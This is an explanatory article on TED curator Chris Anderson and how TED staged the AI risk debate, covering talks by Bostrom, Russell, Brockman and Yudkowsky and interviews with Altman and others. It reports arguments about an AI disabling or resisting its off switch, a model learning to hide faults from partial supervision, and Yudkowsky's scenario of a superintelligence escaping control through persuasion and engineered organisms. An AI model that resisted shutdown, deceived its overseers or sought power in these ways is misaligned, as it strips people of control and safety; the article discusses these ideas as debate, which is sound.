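# Chris Anderson of TED and the AI risk debate: speakers, interviews and views

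## Chris Anderson, TED and the choice of speakers on AI risk

Chris Anderson, a former magazine publisher (not the Chris Anderson who edited *Wired*), led TED from 2001 until October 2025. TED is an American nonprofit that runs an annual conference of short talks and puts many of them online for free. From 2015 onwards, TED's large general audience heard from people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic and from people who are building it. Anderson oversaw the choice of speakers, questioned some of them after their talks and, in later years, interviewed the heads of AI companies at length.

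Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, though there is no agreed exact definition. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than people at nearly everything. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Most of the warnings on the TED stage were about the danger of someone building a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment.

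### From magazines to TED

Anderson spent his early years in India, Pakistan and Afghanistan, where his parents were medical missionaries, and later studied at Oxford and trained as a journalist, according to TED's biography. In 1985 he founded Future Publishing with a $25,000 bank loan. The company began with computer magazines and at its peak published 150 magazines and websites.

According to Future Network's *Proposed Disposal of TED Conferences LLC* (2001), the company bought 49% of TED in July 2000 for $8 million in cash and shares, and an option agreement then obliged it to buy the rest for $6 million. In November 2001 it agreed to sell all of TED for $6 million to the Sapling Foundation, a nonprofit that Anderson had set up in 1995. Anderson was Sapling's only director and also sat on Future's board, which he left. Accounts of the sale tend to confuse Future's purchase with Sapling's.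 Jones, for example, writes in *We're way past peak TED Talk* that Anderson bought TED for $14 million, but that is what Future paid.

TED was then a yearly event in Monterey, California. Future Network's *Approach for TED Conferences LLC* (2001) reported that the 2001 conference brought in $3.3 million. TED posted its first free talks on 27 June 2006, and by September they had passed a million views, according to TED's history page. In 2009 TED began to license local organisers to run their own events under the name TEDx.

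In October 2025, after a nine-month search, TED (2025) announced that Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, would join its board as "vision steward", and that Logan McClure Davda, a longtime TED manager, would become chief executive. TED had turned down offers to buy it outright. Anderson stayed on the board, and his remaining duties were fundraising, community building and "curatorial support".

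### What a curator controls

For most of those years Anderson's title was curator, the person who decides who speaks, in what order and under what theme, though he did not do this alone. According to TED's page for prospective speakers, anyone may nominate a speaker, including themselves, and a selection team reads every nomination. TED pays speakers no fees, and sponsors cannot buy a slot. TED therefore decides whom to invite, but a single invitation does not prove that Anderson personally chose the speaker.

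TED's staff then coach the speakers, starting well before the conference, and hear each talk in advance. *Business Insider*'s *The head of TED reveals the 3-pronged test* lists what Anderson said they listen for: a fresh way of seeing the world, a smarter solution to a problem, and inspiration, which includes some hope that a bad situation can improve. A talk doesn't need all three, though Anderson said it is more powerful if it has them. The hope criterion is awkward for a speaker who thinks AI may kill everyone. Staff who listen for hope will probably encourage speakers to follow a warning with a remedy, and most of the AI warnings at TED do end with one. But several of the speakers already worked on remedies for a living, so TED may not have had to ask.

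The order of speakers matters more at TED than at most conferences, because there are no parallel sessions and everyone hears every talk. Talks are limited to 18 minutes, which TED says it enforces strictly, and panels are rare. A speaker with a frightening forecast therefore speaks uninterrupted, with no opponent on stage. Any challenge usually comes from the next speaker or from the host, who may ask a few minutes of questions after a talk. These questions partly serve to fill time while the crew prepares the stage. Anderson opened one exchange in 2017 by explaining that the crew seemed to be setting up for the next speaker.

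TED also decides when a talk goes online, and it does not publish every talk. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who spoke at a TED conference on AI in October 2023, said that before his talk appeared, TED's fact-checkers wanted PDFs of nearly all of its more than 25 references. He said they rejected one because it was a preprint, and that the lawyers would not let him show a patient's photograph that had already been on national television. Topol thought the checking was good for viewers but sometimes unreasonable. Such checks suit a talk on medical imaging but are much less useful for one on superintelligence, where the argument rests on thought experiments and no paper could confirm the forecast.

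### Four warnings, 2015 to 2018

The run of AI risk talks began at TED2015 with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he argued that a superintelligence would be extremely good at reaching its goal, that nothing guarantees people would like that goal, and that researchers should therefore work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris followed at TEDSummit in June 2016. According to Davey's (2016) summary of his talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he reasoned that superintelligence is on its way if intelligence is information processing, people keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence.

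At TED2017, Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He proposed building machines that serve human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are, and that learn about them by watching people. At TED2018, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued in *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (2018) that learning from mistakes is a poor strategy for a technology as powerful as AGI. He said people should work out beforehand what can go wrong, as NASA did before Apollo 11.

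Four such talks in four years look like a policy. The talks are also very similar. All four speakers said that the danger comes from AI's competence rather than malice, and Bostrom and Russell both used King Midas as an illustration. Harris offered the least in the way of a remedy. His talk had 6.2 million views on TED's site when TED last updated the page, while a copy of Tegmark's page listed 1.7 million, though the two figures may come from different dates.

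A few minutes of questions also added to Russell's talk. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person who reaches for it probably knows that something is wrong. How strong this reason is depends on how unsure the robot is. Anderson asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance, "shifting its own goals" and rewriting its programming. Russell replied that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct, and that it would learn to allow for the bias in books. His reply addressed the concern that the robot would lose its doubt but not the concern that it would change its own goals, and Anderson did not follow up.

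Anderson's other question was better. He asked why not hardwire a rule that the machine always complies when a human tries to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea, because a parent would not want a five-year-old to be able to switch off a self-driving car on the road. The machine therefore has to judge how rational the person is. This means Russell's safe machine would sometimes refuse to let a person switch it off, a point his talk had not made. A sceptic would have asked who checks the machine's judgement. Anderson said he really hoped Russell would figure this out, and thanked him.

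### The 2019 conversation with Nick Bostrom

Bostrom returned at TED2019 for a conversation with Anderson instead of a talk. In the conversation, *How civilization could destroy itself*, they discussed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", from a paper Bostrom was about to publish. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back.

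Bostrom described several ways a ball could be black. A technology might let anyone cause mass destruction, as would have happened if baking sand in a microwave could set off a nuclear explosion. It might give great powers a reason to strike first, or give billions of people a reason to do small things that add up to a disaster, as greenhouse gas emissions could have done if the climate were more sensitive. AGI appeared only in a list of candidates, so the conversation was more about technology in general than about AI.

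Anderson spent much of the time prompting Bostrom to make his next point, but he sometimes objected. He suggested that if nuclear explosions were easy to cause, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom answered that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance. Anderson also disliked the idea that the future is already in the urn, and said he wanted to believe that present decisions shape what comes out. Bostrom replied that a society that keeps inventing will eventually draw all the balls.

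The most productive objection was about restraint, because it led Bostrom to make a specific proposal that the audience could support or oppose. Bostrom had said that a general halt to technology was neither feasible nor desirable, though slower progress might make sense in very limited areas. Anderson said he used to be "fully on board with that" but now wanted to push back. He pointed to the record of "move fast and break things", reminded Bostrom that treaties had helped the world survive nuclear weapons, and asked whether countries should start negotiating strict rules on synthetic biology. Bostrom agreed and proposed that laboratories send their designs to four or five places in the world that make DNA, instead of owning the machines themselves. This was hardly a change of mind, since he had already allowed for exceptions.

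Anderson challenged Bostrom less on the most drastic part of the argument. Bostrom thought that stabilising the world would probably take both global governance and preventive policing, with everyone under constant surveillance. Anderson remarked that mass surveillance was not a popular term, then made the historical case for global governance himself. Bostrom himself insisted on the "huge downsides" of both. When Anderson asked how likely it was that "we're doomed", Bostrom said that the answer depended on definitions and offered to be put down as "a frightened optimist", and Anderson did not ask for even a rough range.

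### The programmes from 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a regular subject at TED, where it had been an occasional one. TED2023 had a session with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and two critics, Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In October 2023, TED held its first conference devoted to AI, in San Francisco, with more than 30 speakers. According to Topol, the computer scientist Andrew Ng opened it by claiming that AI is the solution, not the problem, while Tegmark warned that machines might outsmart people within two or three years. They spoke separately, and Topol would have liked to see them debate each other.

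Two speakers at the same conference were building AI and were also worried about it, which is a reason to be careful about sorting such speakers into camps. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and said he would slow things down if he had a magic wand. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was by that time working mainly on safety.

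Any count therefore needs a rule for classifying speakers. Here, a warner is someone whose main point was a harm from AI, and a builder is someone who makes, runs or demonstrates AI products and whose main point was something else. Everyone else who spoke about AI is neither.

The available evidence for 2024 covers tone better than speaker numbers. TED's note on one session put AI's creative possibilities before its "obvious flaws and potential pitfalls". The AI builders who spoke that year included Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whom Anderson questioned after his talk.

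Anderson framed TED2025 with the question "What are humans for?", according to InspiringApps' *Top AI TED Talks From the 2025 Conference*. The best-known speakers included two technology leaders: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom Anderson interviewed, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Three other well-known speakers gave warnings: the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, though Cadwalladr focused more on the political power of technology companies than on AI itself. The balance across the whole programme could easily have been different, but WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025) also gives the impression of a mix of views.

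TED2026, held in Vancouver from 13 to 17 April, was the first annual conference after the handover, and guest curators put together many of its sessions. The guest curators on day 2 were Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, the social technologist Divya Siddarth, the journalist Angus Hervey and Khan. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) and *Health, wealth and AI* (2026) describe what the speakers on days 2 and 3 said. Twelve of those speakers discussed AI.

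| Group | Speakers on AI, days 2 and 3 of TED2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Sam Wickert, Bilawal Sidhu, Tekedra Mawakana, Reed Hastings, Peter Steinberger | 5 |
| Warners | Gina Raimondo, Carissa Véliz, Jonathan Haidt | 3 |
| Neither | Vitalik Buterin, Leopoldo López, D. Scott Phoenix, Anil Seth | 4 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, said that AI will replace people unless they merge with it, which is both a warning and a sales pitch. Seth, who studies consciousness, argued that AI is not conscious and that people are too quick to see a mind in it.

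The subjects of the warnings had changed more than the numbers. Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, spoke about the 50 million American workers who could lose their jobs. Véliz, a philosopher, was concerned with algorithms used to judge people, and Haidt, a psychologist, with harm to children. On the last day, according to a summary of Greene (2026) in *Au revoir*, the commentator Van Jones warned of social unrest. None of the four argued, as Bostrom and Russell had, that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Of the speakers in the table, Phoenix came closest to making that argument.

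### Is TED too hopeful?

In his 2018 TED talk, Tegmark called the question of what kind of society people want after AGI the elephant in the room. He complained that almost nobody discussed it, "not even here at TED", because everyone was fixed on short-term problems. This was a little unfair to TED, which had by then given three other speakers a slot to discuss superintelligence. But they had talked much more about how to keep control of it than about what it would be for.

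Later critics have found TED more bland than naive. The day after the handover, Duncan Davidson wrote in *The future of TED* that TED had been "playing it too safe" with glossy talks and was too wary of offending either political side. His complaint carries some weight because he photographed the main stage from 2009 to 2016 and is fond of TED. Jones called the talks somewhat formulaic and a little dated, and noted that YouTube searches for them peaked in May 2017.

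The best evidence for the charge that TED leans towards optimism is Anderson's own criteria, which count hope as a merit in a talk. On stage with Bostrom, however, Anderson described the belief that technology is always a force for good as a "naive dream" that he and many others had once had. TED's response came in April, when *Ideas change everything* (Anderson and Ruff-Bell, 2024) listed "a renewed emphasis on debate" among TED's plans. TED's reports on days 2 and 3 of TED2026 describe talks, demonstrations and interviews about AI, but no debate between someone who builds it and someone who warns about it.

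## The TED2023 session on AI: Brockman, Marcus and Yudkowsky

On the morning of Tuesday 18 April 2023, TED held its first big session on AI after the release of ChatGPT, at its annual conference in Vancouver. The conference's theme was "Possibility". Axios' *Postcard from an AI-centric TED* (2023) described a demonstration from the day before, in which Tom Graham, head of the deepfake company Metaphysic, talked on stage while the equipment gave him Anderson's voice and then his face. "We build this stuff and I'm worried," Graham said.

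Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) records the order of the six speakers on the Tuesday morning. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went first, followed by the computer scientist Yejin Choi, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Sal Khan. Khan showed a tutor built with OpenAI's technology, so the session began and ended with OpenAI's products, and most of the warnings came in between.

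*The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (Axios, 2023) reports that in a show of hands, most of the audience said they were excited by AI and most also said they were scared of it. In *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, Leberecht (2023) described a private dinner on AI the next day, where the host asked about 150 guests whether they were "only concerned" or "only excited". One person was only concerned, and half the room was only excited. People who go to a dinner about AI probably like it more than most, but the previous morning's fear doesn't seem to have affected them deeply.

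### Greg Brockman and incremental deployment

Brockman's talk was mostly a live demonstration. ChatGPT proposed a meal, drew a picture of it, sent the ingredients to a grocery service and drafted a tweet. It also checked one of its answers on the web and drew charts from a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers. A handful of people stood to applaud Brockman.

Brockman also explained how OpenAI trained the system. It first learned to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, and then people rated its answers to teach it which ones they preferred. Brockman said the second step can teach the wrong lesson if people check only part of the work, just as a parent who checks only the floor of a child's room may be teaching the child to stuff the toys into the closet. As tasks get harder, people can check less of the work, so he proposed having AI help with the checking.

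*跟TED演讲学英文*, a Chinese page for learning English from TED talks, reproduces the transcript, including Anderson's questions. Anderson began by asking how a company with a few hundred employees had beaten Google. Brockman's answer led them to emergence, in which a system that has grown large enough starts to do things nobody specifically taught it. An early OpenAI model meant only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A later model could add two 40-digit numbers but often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one, so it had learned a method without fully generalising it.

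If larger models keep surprising the people who build them, Anderson asked, "Why isn't there just a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging?" Brockman said these were questions of degree, scale and timing. He defended incremental deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing systems gradually to learn from their use while the stakes are low. People can easily see whether a maths answer is right, he said, but to judge a summary of a book they would have to read the book. He therefore argued that developers should learn to supervise each kind of task properly before moving on to the next, and that the machines should build up a track record.

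This is a reasonable account of how to find mistakes, but Anderson had asked why the risk was not huge, and Brockman described a way to manage it without saying how large it was. The method also assumes that dangerous abilities arrive gradually, and that a system which will later be dangerous shows small failures first. Brockman offered some support for the first assumption by pointing out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. But predicting a score on a known test is much easier than predicting which new ability will appear. His own example of the toys in the closet counts against the second assumption.

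Anderson then asked Brockman how OpenAI's conduct was responsible and not reckless. He had understood that its founders set it up as a nonprofit to hold the big companies to account and, if necessary, slow the field down. Instead, he said, ChatGPT had made Google and Meta rush to respond, and some of their people complained that OpenAI was forcing them to release products without proper guardrails. Brockman replied that the obvious alternative, to build in secret, work out the safety and then "push 'go'", had always terrified him. He thought it was better to "let reality hit you in the face". He said the most common abuse of GPT-3 had turned out to be Viagra spam, though OpenAI had feared that people would use it to spread misinformation and tip elections.

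The audience laughed, nervously according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. The anecdote shows that OpenAI learned something from releasing GPT-3, but also that it had been wrong about what people would do with the product. That is less reassuring when the product is more powerful. Brockman did not address the complaint about the race.

After the joke, Anderson pressed Brockman on whether he would open a box that very probably holds wonderful gifts but has a one percent chance of releasing "unimaginable evils". "Absolutely not," said Brockman. He then told a story that he said was new. At an AI conference in Puerto Rico, soon after OpenAI's founding, he had asked himself whether he would prefer Pandora's box to be five years away or 500. He chose 500, because people would have more time to get it right.

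Brockman used the idea of an overhang to explain why he was still building the technology. He argued that computers get faster and algorithms improve whether or not anyone combines them into a powerful AI. If everyone holds back, the unused potential grows, and whoever finally combines the pieces gets a very powerful system all at once, with no time for anyone to adjust. The argument is serious, but it only works if the pieces improve at much the same rate either way. Anderson had just said that ChatGPT had set the largest technology companies racing, and a race brings more money for chips and research. Releasing products early may therefore speed up the progress that Brockman treated as given. Anderson came close to this objection but didn't make it. He ended by proposing that humanity had "birthed this extraordinary child" and was collectively responsible for teaching it to be wise. Brockman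 agreed, which is unsurprising because the proposal spread OpenAI's responsibility across everyone.

### Gary Marcus's regulator

Choi spoke next and argued that the models lacked common sense and would not gain it by being made bigger. According to Axios, she compared that approach to trying to get to the moon by adding an inch at a time to the world's tallest building. The morning had come closest to a debate earlier, when Anderson put a version of this criticism to Brockman and told him that critics would make it later in the session.

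Marcus was more worried about what people would do with unreliable systems. He warned that they produce convincing falsehoods, including invented *Washington Post* stories, and that the damage to democracy could be severe. He wanted to combine the statistical methods behind ChatGPT with older, logic-based ones that might be more trustworthy. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) also called for a global nonprofit organisation to regulate AI. It would have the support of governments, large companies and the wider public, and be neutral between them.

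According to an AI-written summary by TwinMind, Marcus's plan would require developers to release a system in phases, as drug companies test a medicine, and to make a case that it was safe before it reached 100 million people. The agency would also do research, because nobody had good tools for measuring how much misinformation there was or how much of it came from language models. Brockman and Marcus both wanted to go step by step, but incremental deployment lets the company decide on the next step, while Marcus's plan would make it convince somebody else first.

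Afterwards, Anderson seems to have asked mainly about how to set up such an agency. Marcus was open to several models, including one with a role for the United Nations. He could point to some support, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had just endorsed global governance on American television and a new survey had found that 91% of people wanted AI carefully managed. The survey is weak evidence of support for this particular plan, because almost everyone would favour careful management. The French delegation's *Synthese TED 2023* (2023) mentions two possible precedents, the institutions that limit the spread of nuclear weapons and the physics laboratory CERN. CERN is a place for shared research, while nuclear inspectors exist to catch governments that break the rules. A nonprofit could do the inspectors' job only if governments lent it their power, so Marcus's plan depends heavily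 on whether they would.

### Yudkowsky's six minutes

Anderson introduced Yudkowsky as a late addition who would bring a more urgent voice to the discussion. Yudkowsky had worked on AI alignment since 2001 and said he had more or less founded the field. He told the audience he had learned only on Friday, four days earlier, that he "needed to be here", so he had six minutes and no slides. He read the talk from his phone, according to VC Cafe (2023).

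Yudkowsky began his talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, by saying that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He described them as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers, which developers nudge towards better performance until they work. He said that if companies continue like this, one of them will eventually make something smarter than humanity. He did not know when, but his "wild guess" was that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on.

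Yudkowsky next argued that rewarding a system when people approve of its answers does not produce a mind that wants good things in situations unlike its training, especially once it is smarter than its trainers. He asserted this more than he explained it. The usual reasoning is that people can rate only a system's behaviour, and quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour while people are watching. A system that wants to help and one that wants high ratings may give identical answers for years. Brockman had made the same point with his closet example an hour or so earlier, though he thought better supervision could fix the problem.

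Yudkowsky then argued that people get only one critical try. He suspected that researchers could solve the problem with unlimited time and retries, which is how science normally proceeds. But he argued that a system clever enough to be dangerous will differ in important ways from the weaker ones before it. A method that controlled the weaker systems may therefore fail on the first dangerous one, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

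Yudkowsky and Brockman disagreed most directly about whether lessons from weak AI systems still hold for strong ones. Incremental deployment works only if they do, because it is a plan for learning from mistakes. Neither man gave much evidence on this, since Brockman was drawing on one company's experience with systems that were not yet dangerous and Yudkowsky was reasoning about systems that did not yet exist.

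Yudkowsky used chess to answer those who wanted to know exactly how an AI would win. He could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, because if he could he would play as well as it does, but he could predict that it would beat a human. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who says that a danger without a detailed scenario isn't real. But it proves less than it seems to, because a chess program has an opponent and legal moves from the start, while an AI would need a reason to oppose people and some means of acting in the world.

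Yudkowsky proposed, as his "best bad take", an international coalition to ban large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Governments would track every sale of the specialised chips, monitor every data centre, and be willing to risk a shooting war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. He did not expect this to happen. He expected everyone to die, but he did not think it was his place to decide that humanity was not worth warning.

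### What Anderson asked him

The questioner, labelled only "Host" in one widely read transcript, was almost certainly Anderson, who hosted the session, had just introduced Yudkowsky and also questioned Brockman, Choi and Marcus. The exchange takes up nearly half of the published ten-and-a-half-minute video. His first two questions were about the gaps in the chess analogy.

Anderson first asked Yudkowsky to describe one or two ways it could happen, since an AI would have to escape its controls and command resources in the real world. Yudkowsky said that if somebody sent the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century, people could build it and still be surprised by the cold air, because they would not know the physics. He then listed some possibilities anyway: extreme powers of persuasion, a virus that made people easier to persuade, and artificial organisms built from stronger materials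 than proteins. These were hard to follow, as he admitted they would be. Anderson might have asked for the dull early steps, such as who would make the virus and why they would take orders from a computer, which would have helped this audience more than the exotic biology did.

Anderson then asked why an AI would want to do such a thing when it has no envy, jealousy or anger. Yudkowsky first took this as a doubt about whether the AI would be cleverer than he was, and pulled a stupid face, which got a laugh. After Anderson clarified the question, Yudkowsky gave the central argument of the talk, that almost any goal that is never fully satisfied gives a system a reason to use more and more material and energy, even if its only goal is to make tiny molecular squiggles. People could die as a side effect, or the system might kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Neither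 requires malice, much as Bostrom had argued on the same stage in 2015.

The answer is clear, but it applies only to goals without limit. Many human wants stop when people have enough, and Anderson did not ask why training would produce goals that don't. He then told Yudkowsky that some people in AI feared he could be "a very destructive figure", and asked whether anything was justifiable to prevent these scenarios.

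"I don't think that 'anything' works," Yudkowsky replied. He said that the task needed states and international agreements, and that such agreements tend ultimately to rest on force. He added that he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the "killer argument" against it was that it would fail. This is a practical objection, and Anderson did not ask whether such violence would be wrong if it did work. Anderson also did not challenge the claim about international agreements, which is doubtful because many agreements on trade and climate rest mainly on each country's wish to keep the others cooperating.

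Yudkowsky had just told a general audience that governments should risk armed conflict over a data centre. Anderson's largest omission was not asking the obvious follow-up, which was what they should do if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely extinction is without the ban, but Anderson did not ask for a probability. Nor had he asked Bostrom for one in 2019. He closed by saying that Yudkowsky was "definitely not the only person" to propose some kind of international reckoning. That was true of the general idea, but it made an enforced ban sound similar to Marcus's nonprofit.

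The next speaker, Wang, told the audience that the United States and its allies must put AI to military use faster than their adversaries. "The AI war will define the future of our world," he said. A ban would be hard to agree on because a government that believes this will not readily let foreigners inspect its data centres.

### The leak and the reception

Yudkowsky got some nervous laughter, and many in the audience gave him a standing ovation. Leberecht saw "astonished faces" among the 1,800 attendees and thought Yudkowsky seemed to be grieving already. Leberecht was not much more impressed by the builders, whose concern struck him as casual, and he compared Brockman's approach to "move fast and break things". The French delegation's summary has entries for the morning's other five speakers but not for Yudkowsky.

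TED first kept the recording of Yudkowsky's talk behind a paywall on its conference site. Within weeks a TEDx channel, apparently run by a group in India, put it on YouTube, and Yudkowsky remarked that his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" seemed to have come out early. The video soon disappeared from the channel, and TED officially released the talk on 11 July 2023. Some viewers of the leaked video mistook it for a talk at a local TEDx event and gave it less weight.

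The sharpest criticism came from people who shared Yudkowsky's fears. On AI risk forums, one admirer wrote that Yudkowsky was not a good public speaker and was making people look for reasons to disagree with him. The admirer argued that polarisation would make regulation harder, so Yudkowsky should improve quickly or step aside. Others thought his lack of polish helped, because a man who is visibly upset and reads from a phone does not seem to be seeking status. A third group said the content of the talk assumed too much, and that Anderson's first question showed the audience was still wondering how a program without a body could hurt anyone.

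The third complaint is the strongest, because the questions support it. Both sides relied on impressions to judge whether the talk persuades or polarises, and nobody had asked viewers for their opinions before and after watching it. The ovation is weak evidence for either side, because people also stand up to applaud courage.

Axios had a different complaint, that speakers across the programme said less about what AI would do to jobs, or about the chance that it would favour people who were already rich and powerful over those on the margins. This was mostly fair, though Choi objected that a few technology companies held most of the power over AI. Anderson opened his questions to Brockman by saying that people would have to rethink how they work, but he did not ask who might lose their jobs.

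### Marcus's scores, and what has happened since

A year later, on the day TED2024 began, Marcus (2024) assessed the talks' predictions in *TED, AI, and the test of time*. He thought the optimists had done badly, since image generators still struggled with the alphabet and a scathing review had found that Khan's tutor made mistakes in basic maths. He thought Yudkowsky had not done well either, because the world seemed no closer to a machine with the means or the motive to wipe people out. He judged the "realists", Choi and himself, the best forecasters, because language models were still unreliable and bad actors were using them, as the two had predicted.

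Marcus was grading his own work, but his scores were defensible on the evidence of April 2024. The score he gave Yudkowsky is the hardest to justify, because one year without a catastrophe does not test a forecast about a system that nobody had yet built. Marcus acknowledged that it did not guarantee safety later.

His verdict on the optimists has held up worst. By the end of 2026 AI was far more capable than the faults he listed had suggested, and misspelt words in generated pictures are very weak evidence of what the leading models can do. Fear of extinction is also no longer held mainly by outsiders. In September 2026 PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported that warnings from within the industry had revived the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Marcus still rejects the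 idea that extinction is near. Humanity's survival so far cannot settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky gave no date for the first system smarter than humanity.

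## Interviews with the heads of AI companies

Anderson had only a few minutes to question each of Russell, Brockman and Yudkowsky, but he usually had half an hour or more with the heads of technology companies. Before 2025 he spent much of that time on what they hoped to build. On 11 April 2025 he interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for 47 minutes and spent more than half of that time on danger, power and responsibility.

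### From Elon Musk to Mustafa Suleyman

Anderson invited Musk to describe "what an exciting future might look like" (Bronner, 2017, *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk's 'Boring' TED Talk*). They discussed AI mainly as the software that would let a Tesla drive itself. Musk predicted that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from California to New York without anyone touching the controls.

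Elon Musk's prediction about self-driving did not come true, and five years later Anderson asked him about it. They met at Tesla's Texas factory on 6 April 2022 because Anderson wanted a recording in case Musk could not come to TED, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's TED Talk* (2022). AI and self-driving take up 11 minutes in TED's (2022) chapter list for the video. Because Musk's prediction had a date, Anderson could hold him to it. He pointed out that Musk had forecast Tesla's sales accurately but self-driving badly, and asked why. Musk admitted that he had been overconfident, and explained that early progress had repeatedly misled him about how much was left to do.

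Anderson was easier on Musk about robots. Musk suggested that a humanoid robot should carry a chip that stops it on command and that nobody can alter remotely. Anderson did not challenge this, though Russell had told him on stage in 2017 why a machine that always obeys its off switch is a bad idea. Musk also came to TED2022 a week later, but EnergyNow's *A future worth getting excited about* (2022) lists the main subjects of that conversation as Twitter, his regrets and how his brain works.

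Anderson and his colleague Whitney Pennington Rodgers were tougher on Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, when they interviewed him in 2019. AI was a side issue, discussed mostly as a tool for finding abusive tweets. Anderson compared Dorsey to a ship's captain who listens calmly while his passengers worry about an iceberg, and urged him to turn the wheel.

Altman's first long interview with Anderson was much friendlier. It opened a 2021 season of Anderson's podcast, *The TED Interview*, in which guests made a case for optimism. According to TED's *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), Altman argued that AI could make the future better for everyone and explained OpenAI's "unusual new business model", in which a nonprofit controlled a company that capped investors' returns. By 2025 OpenAI was trying to change that model, and Anderson's questions about it were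 less friendly.

Anderson later handed the podcast to the writer Steven Johnson, according to TED's *Steven Johnson wants to know how enlightenment happens*, so Johnson probably hosted its 2022 conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Anderson interviewed Hassabis himself at TED2024, largely about AI as a tool for science.

At the same conference, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed that people think of AI as a "new digital species". When Anderson asked afterwards what worried him most, Suleyman named autonomy and the ability of a system to improve itself. The open question let Suleyman choose which dangers to discuss, and he chose two capabilities that Microsoft was not yet selling. A year later, OpenAI was selling systems with the first capability, autonomy.

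### Altman at TED2025: safety tests and agents

Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics* has the better of two full transcripts. Anderson began by showing pictures he had made with OpenAI's products. One was of Charlie Brown, and when he remarked that it looked like "IP theft", the audience applauded. Altman said, "You can clap about that all you want." Anderson asked repeatedly whether OpenAI should pay people whose names users put in a prompt. Altman replied that the image generator already refused to imitate living artists, and that sharing revenue with artists who opted in would be good to explore. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman at TED 2025* (2025) overstated this as a plan to pay artists.

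VentureBeat reported that Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, but he never gave that figure. He said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at OpenAI's last count. Anderson then revealed that Altman had told him backstage that something had doubled in a few weeks, though Anderson wasn't sure whether it was computing power. "I said that privately," Altman answered. Reporters seem to have inferred the 800 million from the doubling, perhaps with help from Altman's later remark that about 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot".

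Anderson turned to safety by asking Altman about the scariest thing he had seen inside OpenAI. Altman said there had been "moments of awe", but that the company was not hiding a conscious model or one that could improve itself. He expected people to be able to misuse very powerful models, and mentioned bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improvement that leads to a loss of control. His denial was specific, so later evidence could contradict it. But Anderson had framed the question with rumours of consciousness and apocalypse, which are easy to deny. He would probably have learned more by asking for the worst result of a recent safety test.

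Anderson asked whether OpenAI checked for such dangers before a release. Altman said of course, and pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and what it does if it finds them.

Anderson then asked how many people had left the safety team, and why. Altman didn't know the exact number. He said there were "clearly different views" about safety, but preferred to talk about OpenAI's track record. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus* covers two well-known resignations, those of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligence with him. Leike had said publicly that safety was being given lower priority than products. Anderson named neither man, so Altman could treat the departures as an ordinary difference of opinion.

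"Track record isn't the issue in a way," Anderson said. "No, it kind of is," said Altman. Anderson explained that the technology's power was growing exponentially, and that what mattered was whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. Altman agreed that this was important, then gave much the same defence of incremental deployment as Brockman had in 2023.

Anderson was right that a good record with systems too weak to cause a catastrophe is little evidence about systems that could. Such a record does show whether a company follows its own rules, and Anderson could have challenged Altman on that too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *OpenAI #13* (2025) is the closest reading of the interview, thought that OpenAI's early record on releases was excellent but that the company had begun to rush. He wrote that it had once tested new models for months and now seemed to allow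 days. Altman never said how a shutdown would work, and Anderson moved on.

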